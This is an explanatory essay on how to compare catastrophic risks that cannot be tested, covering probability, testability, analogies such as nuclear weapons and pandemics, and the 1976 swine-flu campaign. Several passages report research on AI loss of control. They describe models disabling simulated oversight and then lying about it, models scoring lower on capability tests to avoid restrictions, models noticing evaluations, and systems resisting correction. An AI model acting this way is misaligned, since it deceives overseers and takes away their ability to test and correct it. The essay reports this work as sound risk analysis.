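# Ranking catastrophic risks that cannot be tested, and what analogies to other hazards contribute

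## Why some catastrophic risks cannot be tested

A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that does severe harm across the world, for instance by killing a large share of humanity. A war that used most of the world's nuclear weapons would be such an event. Research on these risks draws on fields such as astronomy, epidemiology, military history and computer science. Much of it is meant to help governments and foundations decide which dangers to spend their limited prevention money on.

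U.S. Congress (2022) made this comparison a legal duty when it ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risk and gave the Secretary of Homeland Security joint responsibility for it. The *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* by RAND, an American research institute, covers six hazards: artificial intelligence (AI), asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It estimates their likelihood "where feasible". Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can reason from them to large ones, but there is no record of AI systems permanently escaping human control, because it has not happened. An official who puts both on one list has to compare numbers that rest on different kinds of evidence, and may have no number for some entries.

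### Basic terms

An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. A disease that left no survivors would cause extinction, and a worldwide tyranny that never ended might be an example of permanent loss. The American statute, as quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank, counts only human extinction. The wider usage goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 included any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that Bostrom's definitions build one moral outlook into the measurement. They point out that his definitions would count a billion peaceful and sustainable years without major technological progress as an existential catastrophe. People who disagree about whether that would be a catastrophe can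 rank the same hazards differently even if they agree on every probability.

Probability has two common meanings. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) explain both in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, before reviewing 67 published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard. Frequentists derive a probability from how often an outcome occurs over many observations. Bayesians treat it as a degree of belief, which a person revises as evidence comes in. A credence is a Bayesian probability. For example, someone who thinks odds of 4 to 1 against rain tomorrow are fair has a credence of 20% in rain. A prior is the credence a person holds before considering a given piece of evidence. A doctor who knows that one in a hundred patients with certain symptoms has a disease has a prior of 1% before she sees a patient's blood test.

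In most sciences the prior hardly matters because evidence soon outweighs it, but Beard and colleagues stress that this isn't true of catastrophic risks that cannot be tested. Suppose one person gives a claim a 1% probability and another gives it 30%, and both then see a piece of evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Their estimates rise to about 2% and 46%. Ten independent pieces of such evidence would raise the original estimates to about 91% and 99.8%, which is close enough for most purposes. If a subject yields only one piece in a decade, the two people will still be far apart when the decade ends.

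Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself, such as how a fair die will land. Epistemic uncertainty comes from our ignorance of the process. A player may not know whether a die is loaded, for example, but she could probably find out by throwing it a few hundred times. Uncertainty is deep when people cannot agree on the probabilities, the models or even the list of possible outcomes. Advanced AI is an example. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, describes disagreement among experts about human extinction. Some find it a plausible result, while others think that AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour.

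Expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, puts different hazards on one scale. A yearly chance of one in a thousand of an event that kills 8 million people has an expected loss of 8,000 deaths a year. So does a yearly chance of one in a million of losing 8 billion people, roughly everyone alive. But if the chance of the larger event is really one in ten thousand, its expected loss is 800,000 deaths a year, and there may be no record that would expose the mistake. This problem is worst for a speculative risk, a possible catastrophe with neither a record of past cases nor a trusted model.

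### What stands in the way of a test

The astronomer Carl Sagan, whom Beard and colleagues quote, remarked that apocalyptic predictions "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". A long run of safe years is limited evidence because it is a single run. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, and no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war in the 77 years since. If the chance of such a war were 1% a year, the probability of 77 years without one would be 46%. If the chance were 0.1% a year, the probability would be 93%. The record therefore favours the lower estimate by a factor of only two, although the estimates differ tenfold. The record is also biased because only survivors can compile it, and nobody would be left to record an extinction (an observation selection effect).

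Engineers can crash cars into walls instead of waiting for accidents. Nobody can responsibly do the same with a global catastrophe, and partial versions are dangerous too. In gain-of-function research, for instance, virologists alter a virus to learn what would make it spread or kill more readily. Beard and colleagues list several attempts to estimate how likely such work on influenza is to start a pandemic.

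Laboratory findings about AI are just as hard to apply to the real world. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 experimental studies and found none that did well on external validity, which is whether results carry over to real use. They suggest that responsible research on the most dangerous properties may never reach that standard. Weak evidence would then reflect the limits of what researchers can safely try, and would be a poor guide to whether the danger exists. They may be right, but the same limits make a claim of danger hard to refute.

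Unlike asteroids, AI models can also change their behavior in response to a test. Bengio and colleagues reproduce working notes in which OpenAI's o3 model, during evaluations, mentioned the possibility that the task was a test. They also cite experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions.

When a hazard cannot be tested, it is also hard to test the people who forecast it. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", a person with a strong record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. Nobody can score those forecasts for decades, or ever if extinction happens. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which reports these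 figures, adds that a good record on ordinary questions reveals almost nothing about how a forecaster handles very small probabilities. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never goes below 1%. If they answer separate sets of questions, it takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the better one to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead under the logarithmic scoring rule. If they answer the same questions, roughly a hundred thousand are enough, which is still far more than tournaments include.

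Warnings can also change the outcome they predict because, as Beard and colleagues note, people who take a threat seriously may do more to prevent it. If a forecast of 20% for the next decade prompts measures that cut the real chance to 2%, the decade will probably pass quietly and the forecast will look like a false alarm. Beard and colleagues therefore read each estimate as a forecast that assumes people maintain their current level of precaution. They suspect that this overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and laws, though they acknowledge that economic growth can make global systems more fragile.

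### A scale of testability

These obstacles affect some hazards more than others. The table lists hazards from most to least testable. Earthquakes are local disasters, but the table includes them for comparison because seismologists face a milder version of the same problem.

| Hazard | Record of past cases | Theory | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Thousands of small impacts | Well-understood physics | How societies would fare after a very large impact |
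| Earthquake | Very many small events and some great ones | Sound in outline, unable to give dates | The largest event on a particular fault |
| Natural pandemic | Several, of very different severity | Good on spread, weak on which virus comes next | A pandemic far worse than any on record |
| Nuclear war | Two bombs in one war, no exchange between nuclear states | Good on the weapons, poor on decisions | Escalation and its worldwide effects |
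| Loss of control over AI | None | Arguments and simplified models | The catastrophe and several steps towards it |

Asteroids rank first because the record of past impacts and physical theory support each other. Researchers use small impacts to work out how frequency falls as energy rises, then extend that relation to larger impacts nobody has seen. They separately estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* presents this as an exception that depends on the system being purely physical. Earthquakes are physical too, but the faults are hidden underground and nobody can predict the year in which one will break.

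The past is a less reliable guide for pandemics, since viruses evolve and people change how they live. Researchers can fit a curve to past death tolls and use it to estimate the chance of a larger one, but the estimate depends heavily on which curve they choose. Among the studies that Beard and colleagues describe, one on influenza assumes an exponential curve, which makes enormous tolls extremely rare, while one on biological attacks assumes a power law, which makes them only uncommon. For nuclear war, researchers know from weapons tests what a bomb does, but they lack a theory of how people will behave and cannot test how a leader would respond to a false alarm.

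Bengio and colleagues define loss of control over AI as one or more AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with regaining control being extremely costly or impossible. In theory, a system pursuing almost any objective will do better if it gathers resources, stays switched on and prevents interference, so a capable enough system may do these things without being asked. Uuk and colleagues examined eight properties that would contribute to loss of control and rated the overall case "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not a probability. Deception had the broadest support. The only two studies on autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself to other machines, had opposing results.

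Careful reviewers can also disagree about the evidence on situational awareness, a model's use of information about itself and its circumstances. Uuk and colleagues find that the evidence leans against it, because the study with the soundest method found evidence against it. Two other studies reported the property, but their tests do not distinguish such knowledge from memorised text. Bengio and colleagues, however, write that leading models are starting to show it reliably. The essay on unreliable probabilities treats AI as a hazard with neither a reference class (a set of past cases similar enough to yield a frequency) nor a theory, which leaves only guesses. That is hard to dispute for the catastrophe as a whole, but too strong for some of the steps towards it.

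### Testability can change

*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) compares current models of artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task, to the toy models of early climate science. Early in the twentieth century, the scientists Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions about human influence on the climate because they believed different toy models. Satisfactory models began to appear in the 1950s and 1960s, and decades of observation and correction led to the consensus of the 1980s and 1990s. Nielsen doubts that superintelligence will follow the same course, since a system far more capable than its modellers might act in some decisive way that they could not foresee.

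Researchers have nevertheless observed some precursors of loss of control that were previously only argued for. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. They judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but their evidence was published before December 2025. In 2026, AI agents also acted outside their instructions on real networks.

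Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the opportunity. Suppose an analyst gives these conditions credences of 10%, 20% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. Her estimate of the risk is then their product, 1%. If such incidents lead her to raise the propensity to 80%, her estimate quadruples to 4%, but it still depends on her 10% credence in sufficient capabilities, which no incident of this kind has tested.

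### Deciding on incomplete evidence

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve faster than evidence about their effects accumulates. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that fail or do harm, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Developers add to the delay by keeping much of what they know about their systems to themselves, and major laws take years to draft and pass while the best systems improve from month to month. Bengio and colleagues do not recommend a policy or weigh the harm of acting too early against that of acting too late.

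Uuk and colleagues want sustained spending on better tests, though without taking resources from risks that have firmer evidence behind them. They also advise regulators against applying one evidential standard to every hazard, because a danger with complicated causes will look less well supported than an equally serious one with simple causes. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, however, argues that a government that imposes costly restrictions, for example on the open release of AI models, owes the public an explanation, and that a guess expressed as a number is not an explanation. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because thin evidence can justify funding for tests, which is easy to stop if the worry fades, while a ban that falls on particular firms needs stronger evidence.

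An official who leaves AI off a list of catastrophic risks is still ranking it below the risks she includes. Without a test, she can look to similar cases, such as past epidemics or failed predictions of famine, and ask what carries over. She then has to assign credences to events that have never happened and to rival accounts of how they might come about. Finally, she has to use those credences to set priorities, knowing that some rest on thousands of observations and others on an argument.

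## How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy starts from a case people understand, the source, and draws a conclusion about a case they don't, the target. The source has features A and B and an outcome Q. The target shares A and B, so it may also have Q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from 1934, when the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic drugs against spasms. One of them, meperidine, resembled morphine in its chemical structure (A) and made the tails of mice curl into an S (B), which only morphine had done before. Morphine also relieves pain (Q), so he guessed that meperidine might too, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it did.

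Schaumann's conclusion could have been false even if all his premises were true, but he could test it by giving the drug to a rat. Someone who compares advanced AI with nuclear weapons has no such test, so any flaw in the comparison is likely to remain in the conclusion.

### Which similarities count

The philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies as tables with one column for the source and one for the target, and sorted their features using terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the features the two cases are known to share, and the negative analogy consists of their known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that the target may or may not have. If morphine is the source and meperidine the target, the negative analogy includes the fact that only morphine comes from poppies. Pain relief was in the neutral analogy until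 Schaumann's tests showed that meperidine also relieves pain.

Counting similarities is not a reliable way to judge an analogy, because there is no fixed list of properties to count. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, the chance that they agree in another is 90%. But "orbits the sun" and "receives light from the sun" could be one similarity or two, and whoever draws up the list usually wants a particular answer. A similarity can even weaken an argument. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars might support simple life. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, and so more like Antarctica, but the argument is stronger for ancient Mars because cold hinders life.

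Hesse accepted an argument from analogy only if the shared features were causally linked to the outcome in the source, and the two cases had no known difference in anything essential to that link. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a fluid. In Hesse's view, the analogy became unacceptable once they learned that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow.

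Paul Bartha's version is less strict. In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009), he proposes that a good analogical argument needs a clear connection in the source between the shared features and Q, and a reason to think the same connection could hold in the target. The connection is often causal, meaning that the shared features produce Q, but it can also be a mathematical proof or a strong correlation. Benjamin Franklin relied on correlation in 1749, when he listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this attraction. A speculative risk usually has too few observed cases to establish a correlation, so the argument has to be about mechanism.

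Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no single formal scheme covers all analogical reasoning, so the relevance of a similarity depends on facts about the two cases.

### Three uses of an analogy

People use analogies to illustrate an idea, to suggest a hypothesis or to support a probability. An illustration only requires that the listener know the source and that the speaker make clear which feature he means. When the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that building superior AI is "sort of like" inviting an alien species to be our slaves, he conveyed how strange the plan is, even though nobody has met an alien.

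An analogy can suggest a hypothesis only if a connection in the source might also hold in the target and no known difference rules it out. In 1769 Joseph Priestley noted that a hollow charged sphere exerts no electrical force on things inside it, just as a hollow shell of uniform density exerts no gravitational force on them. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so he proposed that electrical force does too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a claim that the hypothesis deserved investigation, with no particular probability attached.

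Supporting a probability also requires some idea of how often the connection leads to Q, and sources whose selection does not favour one answer. A single source can show that something is possible but gives very little evidence of how often it happens, so people who want a number try to count all the similar cases. Much of the trouble with analogies comes from confusing these uses. For example, a speaker may offer a vivid picture to explain what he fears, and the audience leaves thinking that the event is likely.

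Four questions catch most of these mistakes:

1. What produces the outcome in the source?
2. Does the target have it?
3. What known difference would block the outcome?
4. Which rival source gives the opposite answer?

### Testing the comparison with nuclear weapons

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner who left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, has compared it to nuclear weapons. Everyone loses a nuclear war, he said in a remark quoted by Matthew Barnett (2024) in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, and it would be the same if AI systems took over. In Hesse's terms, the comparison looks roughly like this:

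| Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Type of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Give a few people the means to kill very many | Could do the same by helping them make other weapons | Positive |
| States raced to build them before their rivals | States and companies compete to build it | Positive |
| Have no goals of their own | Might pursue goals that nobody intended | Negative |
| Need scarce material that inspectors can track | Exists as files that people can copy | Negative |
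| Rivals have avoided nuclear war with each other | Rivals might or might not show similar restraint | Neutral |

An argument from analogy might use nuclear weapons to support the conclusion that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. Nuclear weapons have never caused one, so the analogy relies on a prediction rather than an observed case. The prediction does have a clear mechanism, since a few governments hold enough weapons to destroy many cities, and a leader might order their use deliberately or because of a false alarm.

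Whether AI shares that mechanism depends on the kind of AI catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two main routes to extinction. One is accidents and misuse, especially the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery system to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than any known. The nuclear mechanism applies fairly well to this route, since people acquire the means of mass killing and may use them on purpose or by mistake.

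The other route, loss of control, is the one Hinton had in mind. It begins when people fail to specify what they want from a very capable system, which then pursues something else and resists correction. A bomb doesn't resist being dismantled, so the history of nuclear weapons provides no evidence about whether an AI system would resist correction. The comparison can still illustrate Hinton's point that rivals would all lose from an AI takeover, which gives them a reason to cooperate if they believe one is possible, but that belief needs a separate argument.

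The third question matters for misuse. An attacker who gets a pathogen design from an AI model must still make and release the pathogen, and those steps could stop many attackers. But a model is far easier to copy than a bomb, so many more people might try. The comparison with nuclear weapons gives no way to weigh the first difference, which lowers the risk, against the second, which raises it.

For the fourth question, electricity is a common rival analogy. It too spread through the whole economy and killed people in accidents, but it caused no global catastrophe. Faults in wiring do local damage, and electricity doesn't make plans. Electricity is therefore a reasonable source for AI systems that do narrow jobs under supervision, but a poor one for systems that act on their own or help people make weapons. Neither source settles the matter for AI in general.

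The nuclear comparison therefore supports taking misuse seriously but adds almost nothing to the case for loss of control. Suppose an analyst gives a catastrophe from misuse a 2% chance and one from loss of control a 3% chance, and treats them as mutually exclusive, for a total of 5%. If she doubles the misuse figure because of the comparison, her total rises to 7%. If she doubles both because "AI is like nuclear weapons", it rises to 10%, but the three points added for loss of control have no support.

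An analogy must be tested separately for each conclusion drawn from it. Some people propose an international AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspection can work because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce. Training the largest AI models requires many specialised chips, so inspectors might be able to monitor training. Once a model is finished, though, anyone who obtains the file can copy it, and there is no scarce material like uranium for inspectors to count. The comparison with the IAEA is therefore more useful for a treaty that limits training than for one meant to stop finished models from spreading.

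### What an analogy does to a credence

Let M be the claim that the mechanism that produces Q in the source also operates in the target. A person's credence in Q is then:

P(Q) = P(Q if M) × P(M) + P(Q if not M) × P(not M)

Suppose she thinks Q has a 30% chance if M is true and a 2% chance if it is false, and she gives M a 10% chance of being true. Her credence in Q is then 4.8%. If an analogy persuades her to raise M to 50%, her credence in Q rises to 16%. If she became certain of M, it would rise only to 30%. If Q were no more likely with the mechanism than without it, the analogy would not change her credence in Q, however many other features the two cases shared.

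This doesn't explain why she should raise M at all, since an analogy often consists of facts that everyone already knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two possible answers. Analogies might help to set the prior for a new hypothesis, before there is any evidence to update on. Or people might sometimes revise their priors after rethinking old facts, although Bayesian theory gives no rule for how much to revise them. Neither answer allows much precision, so two reasonable people could move M by very different amounts in response to the same analogy.

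There is a stronger case for treating new observations of the source as evidence about the target. Animal testing relies on such evidence, and some philosophers of physics argue that laboratory systems which imitate black holes can provide evidence about real ones. Their critics reply that nobody knows whether the model connecting the two describes real black holes. A similar worry arises when people use experiments on today's AI models to predict the behaviour of much more capable systems.

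Several analogies pointing to the same conclusion make it stronger, as textbooks commonly advise, but only if they rest on different features. Barnett's collection of AI analogies includes Russell's alien species, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's use of the sorcerer's apprentice, and a comparison by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra with people who raise baby chimpanzees. In each, somebody takes charge of a thing that may prove too powerful to control. If a listener gives the conclusion a 5% probability and doubles her odds for each analogy, she ends at about 30%. If she recognises that all three rest on the same feature and doubles her odds once, she ends at 9.5%. Even one doubling is too much, because aliens and enchanted brooms have no track record and only the chimpanzees have actually hurt people.

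### The dispute over AI analogies

Barnett thinks people who worry about AI should largely stop relying on analogies, mainly because they choose them selectively. Cotra compares AI to a chimpanzee that may seem charming when young and attack its owner as an adult, and Barnett asks why she did not pick a golden retriever. He grants that the chimpanzee analogy shows that misaligned AI is logically possible, but he sees no reason to think AI will be more like a chimpanzee than a golden retriever. He objects in the same way to comparisons with evolution, which shaped humans to have children but produced people who use contraception. Someone who wants to know whether training gives AI the intended goals could instead look at how a person learns within one lifetime. Barnett would replace such comparisons with detailed arguments about AI itself.

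David Manheim replied that Barnett had not offered an alternative to analogy. The future AI systems they were discussing don't exist yet, so nobody can study them directly. Barnett called his own expectations a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends, but Manheim objected that this also relies on intuition and makes the reasoning harder to see. An analogy at least makes the argument explicit. Barnett's picture of AI systems "born directly into our society" does bring children to mind, although he had labelled that passage as deliberately evocative and not as an argument.

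Another commenter, Chris Leong, said that most people need something concrete. He suggested pairing each analogy with a plausible rival and explaining which is closer to AI, or where AI falls between them. This is the fourth question of the test, and it works well on Barnett's own example. A pet chimpanzee is dangerous because nobody bred its ancestors to live with people, while a golden retriever is gentle because breeders selected for gentleness over many generations. Developers also select for good behaviour when they train AI. The remaining disagreement is about whether training changes what a system is disposed to do or only how it behaves while people are watching, and researchers can investigate that without the analogy.

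Barnett correctly argues that most of these analogies cannot justify a probability estimate. But as his critics point out, giving them up would not provide a model of future AI, because no trusted model exists. The sensible course is to use an analogy to identify the mechanism in dispute, then argue about that mechanism.

### Whether metaphors change policy

Analogies can influence policy whether or not they are sound. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas surveys 55 analogies for AI, from "brain" and "alien" to "tool" and "weapon", and the policies each one tends to suggest. He traces their influence from a technology's invention, through research on its effects and the choice of problems to regulate, to legislation and court rulings. For example, calling data "oil" presents it as a commodity that belongs to whoever extracts it, while calling it "sunlight" presents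 it as a public resource to share, which plays down privacy.

Courts rely especially heavily on analogies. Under American law, online services have broad protection from liability for what their users post. If judges treat a chatbot like a search engine, its developer might share some of that protection, but if they decide the chatbot creates its own content, the developer could be liable for what it produces. Judges have a good reason to follow the closest precedent, since people need to be able to predict the law. That reason doesn't apply to forecasting, because classifying a chatbot as a search engine in law doesn't make it behave like one.

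Maas does not want policymakers to abandon analogies, and he holds that an analogy cannot strictly be "wrong", only more or less suitable for a purpose. That standard is reasonable for a metaphor that frames a debate, but too lenient for one used to predict a catastrophe, because the prediction can be wrong. He does warn that choosing one analogy obscures others, and that the chosen analogy may miss an important trait of the technology or suggest one the technology lacks.

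Experiments show that wording affects policy views, though not all of them test metaphors. Maas describes a 2011 study in which some participants read about crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". Most people in both groups recommended law-and-order responses, but the majority was smaller in the "virus" group, which put more emphasis on measures modelled on public health.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment within a nationally representative online survey. The researchers described AI to some people as "social progress" and to others as a "Pandora's box". They also showed people pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films, or no picture, then asked about developing, funding and banning AI. People who read the "social progress" text reported more support for AI than those who read the "Pandora's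 box" text, while the pictures made no difference. Only "Pandora's box" is a metaphor, so hope and fear may explain the result more than metaphor does.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either a positive or a negative account of AI's effects on the environment, neither of which used a metaphor. The positive account reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies to help people adopt AI. Selective description can therefore change opinion without any analogy, and a government that banned metaphors from its risk assessments would still have to check them for omitted facts.

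## Pandemics as an analogy: fast growth and early action

At the start of February 2020, COVID-19 had killed hardly anyone outside China. By late March, governments across Europe and North America had closed schools and told people to stay at home. Many people learned from those weeks that when a danger grows exponentially, society should act before the harm is visible, because the harm will be many times larger by the time anyone can prove it is coming. Some now apply that lesson to AI.

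### The arithmetic of delay

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If N people have caught a disease and the number doubles every d days, then after t days it is:

N × 2^(t/d)

If cases double every three days, 1,000 cases become about a million in 30 days, because ten doublings multiply the number of cases by 1,024. A government that acts one week late will face about five times as many cases (2^(7/3)).

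Deaths are an even later signal. Suppose the disease kills 1% of the people who catch it, always three weeks after infection. If ten people have died so far, about 1,000 people had caught the disease by three weeks ago. The number has since doubled seven times, to about 128,000.

This arithmetic supports early action only if the growth continues for a while, the growing quantity causes harm at a roughly known rate, and a measure is available to slow the growth. The harm from the extra cases must also outweigh the value of the evidence gained by waiting. Exponential growth always ends; for example, at a three-day doubling time, 1,000 cases would exceed the Earth's population within 70 days, so the spread must slow before then.

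### The warnings of early 2020

Falkovich (2020) described how Americans responded to the first warnings of the pandemic in *Seeing the Smoke*, an essay posted on the discussion forum LessWrong on 28 February. Researchers identified the new coronavirus on 7 January and it had spread beyond China by the 13th, while American media told readers to worry more about seasonal flu. China had 17,000 cases by 2 February, yet share prices reached a record high. On 13 February the news site Vox mocked people in Silicon Valley for worrying. Four days later Falkovich sold a tenth of his shares and started buying respirators and beans. He wrote that cases outside China were doubling every five days, a rate that multiplies them by 64 in a month.

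Falkovich thought people had enough information but were afraid of looking foolish if they acted first. Some of his readers had better reasons for doubt. One recalled that the death rate reported early in the 2009 swine flu pandemic was much higher than the final estimate, because doctors see the worst cases first. Another expected the panic to do more harm than the virus. A third reported that the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 19% chance that the virus would spread to billions of people.

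At a probability of 19%, a reasonable person could expect the outbreak to fade and still prepare for it. Falkovich priced a month's supply of dry food and disinfectant wipes at $100. The supplies are worth buying if being caught without them would cost a household more than about $530.

The press and specialists were also publicly discussing the danger in February 2020, so the story that a few outsiders saw what everyone else missed is partly a myth. A reader who reviewed Falkovich's essay about two years later checked the *New York Times* coverage from that month. The paper had reported on 2 February that the outbreak looked increasingly like a pandemic, though the article was one of about 85 on the virus that week. By the last week of February many of its articles took a pandemic for granted, so the reviewer judged that the essay was roughly in step with the press. CIDRAP (2020), an infectious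 disease centre at the University of Minnesota, quotes a newspaper article of 24 February in which Michael Osterholm and Mark Olshaker warned that people without symptoms could pass the virus on.

Some governments also acted early, with measures they had good reason to expect would work. The journalist Ed Yong writes that South Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong used tests to find infected people, isolated them and traced their contacts. The United States could not do the same because the test it distributed in February was faulty.

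### The pandemic that did not come

American officials had acted early once before. In February 1976, laboratories found a new influenza virus, similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, in recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insiders' account. In 1976 Sencer was director of the Center for Disease Control, the federal agency in charge of the response.

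Blood tests showed that the virus had spread from person to person among more than 200 recruits, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. The government's vaccine advisers saw an unusual opportunity, because earlier pandemics had never left time to make much vaccine. They also had to decide quickly, because manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, after which they could not have resumed production for several months.

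Sencer recommended making enough vaccine for everyone, and President Ford agreed. The programme had a budget of $137 million and vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. No pandemic came, but doctors found more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Officials halted the campaign on 16 December, and a new administration dismissed Sencer the following February.

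The medical harm was small. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* gives an excess of about ten cases of the syndrome per million vaccinations, or roughly 450 cases in all. Between 3% and 10% of patients with the syndrome die, which would mean 14 to 45 deaths. Suppose officials had expected a pandemic to kill 100,000 Americans and the vaccine to save half of them. If the campaign caused 30 deaths, it would have saved more lives than it took, on average, as long as the probability of a pandemic was above about one in 1,700. That calculation leaves out the money spent and the damage to public trust.

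Sencer and Millar conclude that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. Sencer had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but they also concede that the decision to start vaccinating because of Fort Dix alone deserves serious debate. One adviser at the time had wanted to make the vaccine and store it, which would have kept the head start without exposing anyone to side effects unless the virus reappeared. Officials feared that the disease would then spread faster than they could vaccinate. The campaign's pace supports their concern, since vaccinating the whole country at 4.5 million people a week would have taken almost a year.

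The main difference between 1976 and 2020 was the evidence of growth. An outbreak grows only while each infected person infects more than one other person on average. In 1976, the Fort Dix virus spread among young men living close together, and health officials found no cases in the surrounding communities. By late February 2020, the new coronavirus had been spreading for weeks in several countries with different climates and health systems.

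Sceptics can still cite 1976 as easily as alarmed people can cite 2020. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of CSIS, a Washington think tank, even counts COVID-19 among the failed predictions of catastrophe. He compares a pundit's 2019 warning that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions with a toll of 7 million over three years. This is a weak example, because the pandemic arrived within a year of the warning, the 7 million includes only reported deaths, and much of the world stayed at home to limit the toll.

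### How often extreme epidemics occur

Analysts with a long record of epidemics are less tempted to rely on a favourite case. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, collected data on large epidemics from the past four centuries. They found that the rate of epidemics varied widely over time, and that the probability of an epidemic falls only slowly as its intensity rises. They also estimated that the yearly probability of extreme epidemics could triple in the coming decades, because environmental change is bringing people into contact with more animal diseases.

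Marani and colleagues' best-known figure is a 38% chance of living through a pandemic like COVID-19, which they describe as the chance over a lifetime. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought*, a university summary, gives a rate of 2% a year and applies the 38% to someone born in 2000, up to 2021. These statements conflict if the rate is constant. A 2% yearly chance gives a 38% chance over about 24 years and 78% over 75 years, while a 38% chance over 75 years implies only about 0.6% a year.

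Forecasts are a second source of numbers. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, reproduces median answers about pandemics from the same tournament that produced the forecasts of extinction from AI.

| Event | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic with an impact like that of COVID-19 | About 2% a year | Duke-NUS |
| Epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza | 0.27% to 1.75% a year, depending on the period | Marani and colleagues, in an earlier version |
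| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of humanity within five years | 3.62% (superforecasters) or 8.14% (experts) by 2100 | Clancy |
| Engineered pathogen does the same | 4% (superforecasters) or 10.25% (experts) by 2100 | Clancy |

The historical figures are far higher than the forecasts. Even at 0.27% a year, the chance of at least one epidemic on the scale of 1918 between 2022 and 2100 is 19%. Most estimates of the 1918 death toll exceed 1% of humanity, so the forecasters apparently expect the future to be much safer than the past. They may be right, since Marani and colleagues used outbreaks that spread without medical intervention, and laboratories now develop vaccines far faster. But estimates can differ fivefold even for natural pandemics, which have centuries of records.

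None of these figures gives the share of alarming outbreaks that fade, which is what an official in 1976 most needed to know. Estimating it would require counting the outbreaks that faded, but historians of epidemics mostly record the ones that killed people.

### Waiting for a fire alarm

The argument for acting on AI before there is proof predates COVID-19, and Falkovich took his image of smoke from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI safety researcher who thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, could destroy humanity. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) addressed people who wanted to postpone safety research until AGI was clearly close.

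Yudkowsky begins with an experiment that the psychologists Latané and Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He predicted that there would never be such a signal for AGI. When the program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go, for example, one observer could take it as progress towards AGI and another as proof that Go was easier than people had thought.

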